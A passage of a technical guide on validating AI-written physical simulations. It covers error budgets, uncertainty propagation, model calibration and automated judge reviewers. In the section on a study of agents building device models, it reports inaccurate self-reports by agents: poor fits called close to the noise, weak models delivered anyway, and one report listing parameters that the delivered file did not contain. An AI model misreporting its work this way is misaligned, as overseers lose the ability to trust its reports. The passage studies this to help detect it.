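Each of these differs from the true value. The simulation contains model error, error from its inputs and numerical error, while the data contain measurement error. Subtracting D from S removes the true value and leaves:

E = model error + (input error + numerical error − measurement error)

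The tester wants to know the model error. Nobody knows the three errors in the brackets, but it is possible to estimate how large each one typically is. This estimate is a *standard uncertainty*, the standard deviation of the error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard uncertainty of the whole bracket is:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error probably lies within E ± u_val. If the errors follow a bell curve, this interval contains the model error about 68% of the time, and E ± 2u_val contains it about 95% of the time.

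Suppose a simulation gives 102 °C for an engine part where a sensor reads 100 °C, so E is 2 °C. The standard uncertainties are 0.8 °C for the numerical error, 1.0 °C for the inputs and 1.5 °C for the sensor. Then u_val is √(0.64 + 1.00 + 2.25), or about 2.0 °C, and the model error is probably between 0 and 4 °C, which is up to twice the observed difference.

The table shows what happens to the same comparison with better and worse sensors:

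| Sensor uncertainty | u_val | E ÷ u_val | Probable model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.4 | −3.2 to 7.2 |

With the worst sensor, the difference of 2 degrees is well inside the uncertainty, so a careless analyst could report that the simulation agrees with the experiment. But a simulation that gave 105 °C would also agree. The agreement comes from the much larger measurement uncertainty, not from a better model.

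*Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) therefore treats a model's accuracy as ambiguous when E is no larger than the validation uncertainty, u_val. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), which adapted the ASME method for its participants, describes the model error in such cases as within the "noise level". The model is then hard to improve because there is no clear error to correct. When E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E.

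An overseer should compare the whole interval with the error that the application can tolerate. If the engine part can tolerate an error of 6 degrees, the original sensor is just good enough, because the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9. With the worst sensor, the interval runs from −8.3 to 12.3, so the experiment can't show whether the model's error is within 6 degrees. Even a perfect sensor would leave a u_val of 1.3, and reducing that would take a finer grid or better knowledge of the inputs.

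#### Getting the uncertainties right

The formula is easy to program, but its result is valid only if all three uncertainties refer to the same level of confidence. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis uses 95% throughout, so its participants can enter the grid convergence index directly as the numerical uncertainty. In the engine example, which uses standard uncertainties, an index of 1.6 degrees would become a numerical uncertainty of roughly 0.8 degrees.

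The errors also have to be independent. One of Coleman's cases calculates the heat a fluid carries away from the difference between its inlet and outlet temperatures. If someone calibrated both sensors against the same faulty standard, both might read half a degree too high, and the errors would cancel. Treating them as independent would make the experiment look less precise than it is.

The workshop lets participants treat every parameter value as part of the model and set the input uncertainty, u_input, to zero instead of calculating it. Errors in those values then count as model error. This is a sensible way to judge an AI-written simulation if the agent chose the values itself, because a badly chosen conductivity is one of the errors the experiment should expose.

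#### More than one measurement

VVUQ 20 covers one variable at one validation point. An experiment may produce hundreds of readings, and if a tester compares 100 of them using 95% intervals, about five will look like model errors even when the model is perfect. The readings may also share an error, such as one from a badly calibrated sensor, that makes many of them disagree with the model at once. ASME's supplement, VVUQ 20.1, combines several variables, places or times into one assessment and accounts for shared uncertainties.

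A single difference also gives little information when the real objects vary. Suppose the measured strengths of a batch of parts are spread evenly between 95 and 105, and the simulated strengths between 90 and 110. Both averages are 100, so E is zero, even though the simulation predicts some parts weaker than any in the batch. The *area metric* is instead the area between the two cumulative distributions, the curves that show what share of the parts falls below each strength. Here the area is 2.5, in the same units as the strength.

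### The objection from open systems

Some researchers object to the word "validation" itself. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. (By verification they mean establishing that a model is true, which is far more than checking that a program solves its equations.)

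A correct model's predictions will match the observations, but an incorrect model's predictions can match them too, because different models can produce the same output and errors within one model can cancel.

The rest of the argument is about *open systems*, in which the modeller never knows everything that affects the outcome. A groundwater model, for instance, has to assume a permeability for rock that nobody has drilled into. If its prediction fails, the theory or an assumed value may be wrong. Even if the prediction succeeds, conditions can later change in a way the model doesn't include.

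Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that observations can confirm a model but never validate it. More numerous and varied matches confirm it more strongly, though never completely. They think models are most useful for exploring questions and guiding further study. They also worry that the word "validated" makes a model sound true to the public, for example when an agency uses the model to decide whether buried nuclear waste will stay where it is.

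Engineers can accept nearly all of this, because they define validation as assessing how well a model represents a system for a stated use, not whether the model is true. The result is a matter of degree, such as an error of 0 to 4 degrees at one operating point. Roache counts even weak agreement as validation if it is quantitative and has some scientific or engineering use. He also accepts lower standards where controlled experiments are impossible, as in climate modelling.

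This reply works better for models of brakes than for models of nuclear waste repositories. A carmaker can test brakes thousands of times under the conditions drivers will meet. Nobody can test a repository for ten thousand years, so almost all of the model's intended use lies outside the validation domain, where a measured E is little guide to the model's accuracy. Oreskes and her co-authors also have a point about the word "validated", since people often leave out the conditions when they apply it to a model.

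The engineers' reply also doesn't solve the logical problem, because different models can still fit the same data. This happens with models of rock formations and the climate, and a recent study found it in AI-built models of ordinary machines too.

### Language models as suppliers of models

Companies often pay an engineering office to build a model of a device from a description and some test data. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave this job to agents based on sixteen language models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven open-weight models.

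The agents had to model five devices: a mass on a spring with a damper, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, a battery-powered drive train and a switching magnet. They worked in Modelica, a language for assembling models from library components such as springs, resistors and gears. Each agent received a description, the measurements and, for the first four devices, the noise level of each sensor. It had to choose the components, fit their parameters to the data and deliver a model file with a report, in one attempt and without feedback. The descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, the sled's description didn't mention friction, so the agent had to notice it in the data.

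Only the magnet's data came from a real device. The researchers generated the other data by running a hidden reference model and adding random noise, so agreement with those data isn't validation in Roache's sense. The advantage of simulated data is that the researchers knew the right answer.

For the first four devices, they scored a model by dividing its typical difference from the data by the sensor noise. A perfect model would score about 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model has an independent error b, the score is about √(σ² + b²) / σ. They accepted scores up to √2, or about 1.41, where the model error is as large as the noise. As in the engine example, worse sensors make this limit looser. The model had to meet the limit on the experiments used for fitting and on a validation experiment that the agent could see but wasn't allowed to fit. They later checked the model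 on five more experiments that no agent had seen.

Seven of the language models never met the limit. The other nine produced 138 graded results for the four simulated devices, and 85 of these were accepted. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all four devices every time.

#### A motor that creates energy

One accepted model of the drive train scored 1.03 on every experiment, which corresponds to a model error of about a quarter of the noise. It also passed the five hidden experiments. But over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, its motor turned 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy into 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

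The conversion inside a motor follows two equations:

voltage = k × speed

torque = k × current

Electrical power is voltage times current, or k × speed × current. Mechanical power is torque times speed, which gives the same product because the same constant k appears in the equations for voltage and torque.

Modelica's library has a motor component that uses a single constant, k, in both the voltage and torque equations. The agent, which used the small language model Qwen3.8, instead built the conversion from separate parts and fitted a constant for each equation independently. It got 0.614 for voltage and 1.158 for torque, so the mechanical power was always 1.89 times the electrical power.

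The data couldn't expose this mistake. The current i in the motor follows this equation, where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and k_e the constant in the voltage equation:

L × (rate of change of i) = U − R × i − k_e × speed

Multiplying U, R, L and k_e by the same number doesn't change the equation's solution for i. The torque doesn't change either, because it depends on the other constant. The data contained only current and speed, so more readings of the same kind would have fitted equally well. A voltmeter reading would have revealed the problem, because the model's battery voltage was too low by a factor of about 1.87.

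Frochte and Schmidt found the mistake with a power balance, which needs no measurements. In any physical system, the power going in must equal the sum of the power coming out, the power lost to friction and similar effects, and the rate at which stored energy grows. The conversion in a motor neither stores nor loses energy, so the check only needs to compare electrical with mechanical power. The researchers allowed a difference of 1%.

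The check supplements the data but doesn't replace them. A motor model that used the same wrong k in both equations would still balance energy perfectly. Comparing the model with the data would reveal the error, since changing k by 1% in the reference model raises the score to as much as 2.25. Similarly, the carbon dioxide simulation of Taverniers and colleagues conserved mass even though it injected the wrong amount.

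Mistakes like the energy-creating motor seem rare. Of 68 models with a motor or similar converter, 67 passed the power balance, mostly because their agents had used the library component. Frochte and Schmidt looked through all 162 models that followed the building rules and found no other noticeable violation. But the check takes only one simulation, so an overseer has little reason to skip it.

#### Thirteen structures for one device

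The accepted models of the drive train had at least thirteen different structures. Most of the differences don't affect the motion. For instance, some agents modeled the rotor and the load as one rotating mass and others as two. That choice can still matter to an engineer who later redesigns one of the parts, but no measurement of the existing machine would show which version is right.

One physical difference was that the reference model has viscous friction, which increases with speed, while some accepted models had a constant friction torque of about 17.4 newton metres. In the experiments the output speed stayed within 15% of its average after the start, so the viscous friction changed by less than 3 newton metres, which is small compared with the 50 to 600 newton metres applied by the brake. At much lower speeds the viscous friction would almost disappear, but the constant friction would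 stay the same.

A statistical test could have distinguished the two versions. Over about 14,000 readings, the sum of the squared errors, in units of the noise, was about 300 higher for constant friction. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it raises the typical error by only about 1%, and both versions scored 1.03 or less. Accepting any model within a tolerance discards this information. Asking an agent to fit a rival model and compare the two sums would be an easy way to recover it.

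Frochte and Schmidt also tested whether the models of the other simulated devices stayed accurate when the device changed. They increased one property, such as the mass or the spring stiffness, by half and made the same change in each accepted model. All 39 models of the damped spring and the motor still met the limit. Only 6 of the 19 sled models did, because the original data weren't enough to determine how the sled's friction worked. For comparison, the researchers fitted equations with no physical meaning to the same data. One set had matched the damped spring well enough to pass, but after the change every set exceeded the limit by a factor of about a hundred or more.

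The motor models also diverged when the researchers tripled the input voltage. The worst score was at most 1.35 for models with the right inductance and 6.3 for one with half that inductance. Most of these models had passed because the results of the original experiments barely depended on the inductance.

#### Poor fits that the agents delivered anyway

Forty-six models followed the building rules but missed the accuracy limit, not counting two files that lacked their fitted values. Of these, 40 missed the limit even on the data they had been fitted to, with a median score of 3.6. The other six fitted the original data but failed on the new experiment.

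The agents knew the noise and had calculated their errors, so they could have found this out by dividing the error by the noise. In 23 of the 40 cases, the agent reported an error above the noise or a weakness in the model but delivered the model anyway. In another 11, the agent described a poor fit as close to the noise. In one of these, the current was off by 0.858 amperes when the noise was 0.5, which gives a score of 1.72. All 40 cases came from language models that had succeeded on another device, so general inability doesn't explain the failures. However, nobody had told the agents how close the fit had to be.

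Many of the failures on the damped spring and the sled came from how the agents estimated the applied force between measurements. The data files listed the force every 0.05 seconds, and many agents drew straight lines between the values, which turned each sudden push into a gradual one and slightly delayed it. The fitting procedure then partly compensated by changing the mass. Of the 22 poor fits for these two devices, 17 used straight lines, while none of the 38 accepted models did.

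This mistake also made independent models agree with each other. Eight models of the sled, written by language models from four companies, had a mass wrong by about 2.5%, and two of them matched to four significant figures. An overseer who compared only these models would have found their agreement very convincing.

The reports also didn't always match the files. In one run, the report listed parameters within 0.1% of the right values, but the file still contained the agent's starting guesses, and its error was 750 times the noise. An overseer is safer running the delivered file than relying on the agent's numbers.

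#### Telling the agents the threshold

In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of agent and device that had often gone wrong: Sonnet 5 with the damped spring, Sonnet 5 with the sled, and Qwen3.8 with the sled. Some agents received only the original instructions. Others also received the accuracy limit, and some of these were told to compare their errors with it, repair the model if necessary and report any shortfall.

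| Instructions | Accepted models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 9 |
| Accuracy limit added | 5 of 11 |
| Limit, plus an instruction to compare and repair | 8 of 13 |

Giving agents the limit changed their reports even more than their models. Of the 24 agents that received it, 23 compared their errors with it, and none described a fit with error above the limit as close to the noise. Even with the limit, Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one of eight attempts at the sled, but it said in its reports when its models fitted the data poorly. Every agent that succeeded had found a better way to reconstruct the applied force, which it could not have learned from the limit.

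These are small numbers, and the researchers deliberately chose combinations that had failed, so the effect would probably be smaller elsewhere. But stating a tolerance takes only one sentence and makes an honest report much more likely.

#### The real magnet

The magnet shows why the choice of metric should depend on the intended use. Its current and movement change abruptly within milliseconds, so a model that switches slightly too early or too late has a large momentary error. The test used for the other devices would have accepted only one of 35 models. The researchers instead compared nine features, including how fast the magnet closes and releases, with tolerances of 5% to 30%, and 14 models passed.

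The person who built the magnet rated most of the models without knowing these results, and models that missed more features mostly got lower ratings. The list was still lenient, since five of the seven models the builder rated "not good" passed it.

The builder also read seven of the models in detail. Two behaved too similarly to tell apart from the builder's ratings. One, from Opus 5, had magnetic poles close to their measured size, and the builder would have adapted it for a magnet of a different shape. The other, from Kimi K3, left out the outer pole and included a width of 68 millimetres that matched nothing in the device, and the builder would have refitted it from scratch. This is one expert's opinion of seven models, but it suggests that someone who knows the device should read a model before anyone reuses it.

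### What an AI system can do, and what needs new measurements

An AI system can do most of the calculation in validation. It can search for published experiments, simulate their conditions, calculate E and u_val, check that energy and mass balance, and build alternative models of the same device. The agents in Frochte and Schmidt's study were less reliable at deciding when a fit was good enough, so a person should state the tolerance in advance, based on the intended use.

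More calculation can't make up for the limits of existing data. The agent may have already used the data to fit the simulation, or the data may come from conditions that differ from those being simulated. Famous experiments are a weaker test than they appear, because their results may have been in the language model's training data. A measurement taken after the simulation is finished avoids this problem.

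AI systems could also help choose which measurement to take. For the drive train, Frochte and Schmidt simulated stronger brake loads to find one that would distinguish the two kinds of friction. At twice the largest original load, a model with constant friction still scored no more than 1.1. Its score exceeded the limit only under a load that brought the machine almost to a standstill, at about four times the current. An agent could run the same search before anyone booked a laboratory. But simulation can't show which kind of friction a real machine has, so someone still has to slow the machine down and measure it.

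## Quantifying uncertainty in a simulation's output

Comparing a simulation with measurements shows how wrong it is under the tested conditions. Engineers usually want predictions for other conditions, such as a heavier load or a new design, and they need to know how far off those predictions could be. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates this from what people don't know about the inputs, the numerics and the form of the model.

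Input uncertainty comes from loads, material properties and starting conditions. Numerical uncertainty comes from grids, time steps and random sampling, and the error bands described earlier cover it. Model-form uncertainty comes from physics that the equations leave out or get wrong. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, give a similar list and warn that quantifying a single source is usually not enough. They find model-form uncertainty the hardest to deal with, because analysts struggle to express it as a parameter they can vary.

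### Variability and lack of knowledge

Suppose a steel bar sticks out from a wall and carries a load on its free end. The load changes from day to day. This variation is *aleatory uncertainty*, and a year of records would describe it better but wouldn't reduce it. The bar's stiffness is fixed, but nobody has measured it. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, or lack of knowledge, and a single bending test would remove most of it.

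Uncertainty about the same quantity can be aleatory or epistemic, depending on who is asking. A manufacturer who ships ten thousand bars has aleatory uncertainty about their stiffness, because it varies from bar to bar. Someone who has bolted one of those bars to a wall has epistemic uncertainty, because that bar has one stiffness and they don't know what it is.

### From uncertain inputs to an uncertain answer

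The free end of a cantilever sinks by

deflection = P L³ / (3 E I)

P is the load, L is the length, and E measures how strongly the material resists stretching. I depends on the cross-section, and for a rectangular bar it is width × depth³ / 12. A steel bar 1.2 metres long, 60 mm wide and 40 mm deep sinks by 9.0 mm under a load of 1,000 newtons.

Now suppose the load has a standard uncertainty of 10% and the stiffness, E times I, has one of 5%. The usual way to find the uncertainty in the deflection is *Monte Carlo propagation*:

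1. Give each uncertain input a distribution. Here the load could follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 newtons and a standard deviation of 100.
2. Draw a random value for each input.
3. Run the simulation with those values and record the deflection.
4. Repeat this many times.
5. Summarise the results by their average, their standard deviation and the share that exceed any limit the user cares about.

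This needs thousands of runs, so analysts often replace an expensive simulation with a cheap approximation fitted to a few of its results. A formula as simple as this one has a shortcut. When independent quantities multiply or divide each other, and their uncertainties are fairly small, the squares of their relative uncertainties add up:

√(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

The deflection is therefore uncertain by about 11%, or 1.0 mm, and probably lies between 7 and 11 mm. This is less than the 15% you would get by adding the load and stiffness uncertainties, because the two will rarely both be off in the worst direction.

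*Sensitivity analysis* ranks the inputs by how much of the uncertainty they cause. The load accounts for 0.0100 of the 0.0125 under the square root, or 80%. Halving its uncertainty would reduce the total to 7%, while halving the uncertainty in the stiffness would only reduce it to 10%. If there is money for only one measurement, the load is the better choice. Because the length is cubed, a 2% uncertainty in it would contribute a 6% uncertainty to the deflection, more than the stiffness does.

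### A narrow band around the wrong answer

Suppose the program swaps the width and depth of the bar. The second moment of area, I, is then 2.25 times too large, and the deflection comes out at 4.0 mm instead of 9.0 mm. Every random run is wrong by the same factor, so the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the average and the relative uncertainty stays at 11%. The program reports a deflection of 3.1 to 4.9 mm, which looks carefully worked out but is far from the correct 9.0 mm.

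If the bar must not sink by more than 6 mm, the faulty program puts the probability that it will at less than one in ten thousand, when the real bar would do so almost every day. The sensitivity ranking doesn't reveal the fault either, since the load still accounts for 80% of the uncertainty. Uncertainty quantification shows how the program's answer responds to its inputs, which is useful only if the program calculates the right thing, so the program has to be verified first.

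*EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI agent made this type of mistake. The agent wrote its own program to simulate a disease spreading through a network of changing contacts, but the program updated people's states in the wrong order. The first patients recovered too early to infect others, so the program underestimated both the size and the probability of an outbreak. More runs would have made these estimates more precise but no more accurate, as with the factory model and the operator's break.

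A mistake can also make the band too narrow. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written simulator of loan applications. In the historical records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. The program ignored the recorded times and always used one day, so it reproduced the history perfectly. When the researchers changed an applicant's time to one second, the program still used a full day. An analyst who gave that time a wide distribution would see no effect on the output and conclude that the time didn't matter.

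Abdul-Muumin and colleagues propose a simple test: swap the input for that of another case and check that the output changes, but not at any point before the input does. Programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave 277 wrong answers to what-if questions, about 4% of the total. Requiring the program to reproduce history left 207. Adding this test and others like it left 5, although it also rejected some correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three program-writing systems they tried, so it could be much smaller with other systems. But the test takes only a run or two, and there is little point in propagating an uncertain input through a program whose output doesn't depend on it.

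Sensitivities are also worth comparing with what an engineer would expect. If the analyst of the swapped bar had varied the width and depth separately, they would have found that a 1% change in width affected the output three times as much as a 1% change in depth. It should be the other way round, as a plank shows by bending less when it is stood on its edge.

### Correcting for what the model leaves out

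The cantilever formula assumes the wall holds the bar rigidly. Suppose a real clamp gives a little, and the bar sinks by 10 mm instead of 9.

The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the best-known treatment of such errors in 2001. They write each measurement as

measurement = simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the load and length, and θ for the parameters that need calibrating. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the difference between the simulation and reality that remains even with the best parameters. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that this lets the analyst state how smooth and how large the discrepancy is likely to be. The analyst then estimates θ and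 δ together from the data and adds the estimated δ to the simulation's output to correct its predictions.

The data can't always separate the effect of the parameters from the discrepancy. The extra millimetre could mean that the bar is 10% less stiff than its nominal value, or that the stiffness is right and the discrepancy is 1 mm. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) calls this confounding inevitable, because several combinations of parameters and discrepancy produce the same observations. Testing other loads wouldn't help here, since a softer bar and a loose clamp both make the extra deflection grow in proportion to the load.

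Changing the length does separate them. The bending of the bar grows with the cube of the length, but the contribution of the clamp grows only with the square. The table gives the deflection in millimetres for three lengths, when all of the measurements came from the 1.2-metre bar:

| Length | Original model | Stiffness lowered by 10% | Original model plus 1 mm | Real bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 1.13 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.38 |
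| 1.2 m | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.4 m | 72 | 80 | 73 | 76 |

Both corrections work perfectly at 1.2 metres and fail elsewhere. For the short bar, adding the discrepancy gives a worse prediction than the uncorrected model. The main objection to the method is that a discrepancy fitted in one regime may not hold in another. Using a Gaussian process is more cautious than adding a fixed millimetre, because away from the data its uncertainty band widens and its estimate gradually returns to the analyst's initial assumption. But the prediction there depends mostly on that assumption.

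The method does better if the user only wants predictions close to the data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable parameters but is more robust at predicting the physical response. That makes sense, because errors in the parameters and the discrepancy can cancel out. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites work by Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, who found that only prior knowledge of the discrepancy's form reduces the bias in the parameters. For the bar, that would mean knowing that the clamp is loose.

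Measuring under several conditions, such as two lengths in this example, reduces the confounding but doesn't eliminate it. Some statisticians also reduce it by constraining the discrepancy so that it can't have the same effect as a change in the parameters, according to *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026).

With an AI-written program, the discrepancy may also compensate for a coding mistake. The program that swapped width and depth predicts 4 mm, so a discrepancy of 6 mm would make it match the measurements exactly. An overseer should look for a mistake before accepting a discrepancy larger than the prediction.

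### Probability boxes

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Christopher Roy and William Oberkampf (2011) object to treating lack of knowledge as randomness. They give a probability distribution to aleatory inputs, which vary by chance. Epistemic inputs, which are uncertain because knowledge is missing, get only an interval if there are no grounds for saying which values in it are more likely.

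For the bar, we again assume that the wall is rigid. The load still varies with a standard deviation of 10%, but the owner knows only that the stiffness lies within 10% of its nominal value. The analyst picks a stiffness from that interval, runs the simulation with many random loads, and plots the share of results below each deflection. Repeating this for other stiffnesses gives a family of curves. The region between the outermost curves is a *probability box*, or p-box.

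Suppose the bar shouldn't sink by more than 10 mm. The stiffest bar in the interval exceeds this limit on about 1% of days, and the softest on 50%, so the p-box gives a probability of 1% to 50% of exceeding it. If the analyst instead describes the stiffness by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, Monte Carlo propagation gives a single probability of about 17%. This is useful to a manufacturer, because it is the average over many bars. The owner of one bar may find it misleading, since their bar could exceed the limit on half of all days.

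Roy and Oberkampf then widen the box to allow for numerical error and for the form of the model. To allow for the model's form, they use the area metric from the previous section, which is the area between the predicted and measured distributions. If that area is 1 mm, moving each edge of the box outwards by 1 mm widens the range to between almost zero and 84%.

That answer is honest but not very useful, and critics of p-boxes can fairly say that a decision-maker needs a narrower one. The method also shares the discrepancy term's weakness, because somebody has to extrapolate the area metric to untested conditions. A value of 1 mm at 1.2 metres can't be used to predict the 4 mm that the loose clamp adds at 2.4 metres. Still, when an AI system wrote the program, widening the band seems safer than correcting the prediction, because the mismatch stays visible.

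### When the same request produces different models

AI authorship adds a source of uncertainty that the developers of older methods had little reason to consider. An AI asked for the same simulation ten times may write ten different models. In the study by Frochte and Schmidt, the accepted models of one drive train had at least thirteen different structures among them.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) sorts the causes of variation by where they arise. The language model's calculations can vary slightly with how the provider groups requests, the agent may retrieve different documents, and its tools may return different results. Fixing the random seed usually doesn't remove the variation when a provider runs the model.

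The variation in results depends on how much the language model decides. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system in which the language model fills in a specification and fixed templates do the solving, and reports three requests run five times each. For an elastic cantilever and a cracking plate, the results were identical to the last digit. For a bar that deforms permanently, the deflection had a standard deviation of 2.6%, but the generated program was the same each time, so the variation came from the solver. This repeatability does not show that the answers were right, since the system would repeat a wrong answer just as consistently.

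There is little published evidence of this kind for agents that write the whole simulation. The larger studies concern data analysis, where the agent also makes many defensible choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 coding agents the same stock-market data and asked them how six properties of the market had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. About 95% of the variance came from the choice to count volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

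An overseer who has several AI-built simulations can use the same approach and group the results by the choices behind them. If the models with a rigid clamp give 9 mm and those with a flexible clamp give 10 mm, the overseer knows to find out whether the clamp is rigid or flexible. Averaging the results to 9.5 mm would hide the clamp's effect. Some of the spread may come from measuring different quantities, such as dollar volume and share volume, rather than from error, and the user can say which one they meant.

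#### Why agreement can mislead

A small spread is much weaker evidence. Suppose all the models share an error of 10%, and each also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 2%. Ten models will agree to within a few per cent, and their average will have a standard error of only 0.6%. But the average will still be about 10% wrong, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error, and the differences between the models don't reveal it.

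The damped spring in Frochte and Schmidt's study is an even clearer case than the sled. Eight models, built by three language models, underestimated the mass by 1.04% to 1.06%, so the error was about fifty times the spread. The same shortcut with the force data caused the error.

Using language models from different companies should help somewhat, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends at least two providers for data analysis. But it didn't help with the sled models, which came from four companies. Studies also disagree about how widely agents explore. Gao and Xiao found that their agents tried a narrower range of methods than human research teams had. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study by Bertran and colleagues in which the spread of results was comparable to that of human analysts. Changing the language model or its assigned persona shifted those results, so the spread partly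 reflects which models and personas the overseer chose.

Agreement between agents is even weaker evidence when they can see each other's work. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of results narrowed sharply, largely because the agents imitated those reports. In trial runs without proper isolation, agents also found and copied each other's output. An overseer who wants independent models has to prevent the agents from seeing each other's work.

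*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that when defensible analyses are easy to produce, people can report the ones they like. If someone commissions ten simulations of a bar and shows the safety inspector only the one in which the bar is stiffest, the inspector can't detect the selection from that program. The overseer should ask how many models the agent built and see the results of all of them.

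#### Weighting the models by how well they fit

Some researchers use statistics to compare candidate simulators written by AI. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, has a language model propose eight simulators, each with plausible ranges for its parameters. The method estimates how probable the observed data are under each simulator, averaged over those ranges, and turns these probabilities into weights. A simulator with needlessly wide ranges loses weight because it assigns more probability to outcomes that didn't happen. The language model then writes variations on the leading candidates, and the process repeats.

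This is better than counting every model equally, since it uses the data to separate good models from bad. But Mishra-Sharma stresses that the weights apply only to the candidates in the final comparison. Suppose two candidates have no adjustable parameters, and one misses a measurement by five standard deviations and the other by six. If they started out equally plausible, the first gets a weight of 99.6%, although it is almost certainly wrong.

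*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised version of a similar method approaches the correct distribution over models as the number of candidates grows. The proof assumes that the language model has some chance of writing every plausible model. If it never writes one with a flexible clamp, generating more candidates won't help. An overseer should therefore also check whether the winning model fits the data well, not just better than the other candidates.

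### Agents that do the uncertainty analysis

Agents can already do the mechanical part, which is running a simulation many times with different inputs. From a single request, the agent in the FEniCS study ran 25 simulations of a plate with a hole in under three minutes, varying the thickness and the hole's radius. It reported that the stress depends on the radius but not on the thickness, as theory predicts for that loading. But the input ranges, such as thicknesses from 1 to 5 mm, were design options, so this was a sensitivity study that skipped the step of deciding how uncertain each input is.

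In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists went further and asked an agent to carry out a complete measurement on archived collider data, including the propagation of systematic uncertainties. They present it as a proof of concept, and a single measurement is little evidence of how often agents get this right. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) only sketches how an agent might run a campaign of simulations, including choosing the points, comparing the results with data and listing the failures. People would specify the input distributions.

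That division of labour seems right for now. An agent that needs an uncertainty for the load can easily write down 10%, and nothing in the output will show whether the figure came from a year of records or had no basis at all. Using 20% instead would raise the uncertainty in the deflection from 11% to 21%. An overseer should ask for the source of every range, and could first have the agent analyse something like the cantilever, where the overseer can work out the answer by hand.

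## Automated reviewers that check AI-written simulations

The checks in the earlier sections require training, for example to choose a manufactured solution or recognise that three grids are too coarse for the formulas to apply. Many people who ask an AI system for a simulation lack that training. Several research groups have therefore built automated reviewers, which examine a simulation and accept it, reject it or send it back. Some reviewers apply fixed numerical rules, some use a language model to judge the simulation, and most combine the two.

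### Checking a problem before solving it

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes one of the more ambitious reviewers. A language model first turns the user's request into a specification file with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the quantity the user wants and the error they can tolerate. The Judge Agent then checks five things before anything runs:

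1. The units match in every equation.
2. The boundary and starting conditions are complete and don't contradict each other.
3. The problem is *well-posed*, which means that it has exactly one solution and that a small change in the data changes the solution only slightly. The chosen numerical method must also converge to that solution.
4. The file describes a recognisable type of problem.
5. The computer can handle a grid fine enough for the accuracy the user wants.

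For the heated rod, the second check would reject a file with no starting temperature, and the third would reject a time step long enough to make the computed temperatures grow without bound.

If a file fails, the system redesigns it, up to three times. If it passes, another agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge then checks whether the solution conserves the quantities it should, keeps the symmetry of the problem and stays within physical limits. In Yang's example from medical imaging, the system ran without the Judge and reconstructed a scan as if the X-ray measurements covered 360 degrees, when they covered 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which a simple rule can detect because only positive values are possible.

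When a reviewer rejects a bad method, the replacement can also fail. In a methane combustion problem, GPT-4 Turbo chose a time-stepping method unsuitable for reactions of very different speeds. The Judge rejected it, but GPT-4 Turbo's second attempt used too loose a tolerance and gave an error of 18%, above the 10% limit.

### Counting the failures

Yang reports that the Judge reduced silent failures, which are wrong answers given with no warning, from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases. Without the Judge, there were 56 silent failures. The five checks caught 48 of these and the audit caught another six, which left two.

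Of the 134 cases, Yang used 12 to design the checks and wrote another 50 to probe the system's weak points. The other 72 are the most informative, because 12 scientists at different institutions each sent six problems they had already solved with their own tools. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected all the problems before the system ran any of them. The system solved 64 of the 72 (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. The Judge helped most on the research-level problems, where it raised successes from 7 to 19 out of 24.

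A success rate of 89% seems to conflict with a failure rate of 1.5%, but most of the unsuccessful tasks didn't fail silently:

| Outcome with the Judge | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 58 |
| Correct answer, but the audit raised a warning | 6 |
| Rejected because the problem was ill-posed | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

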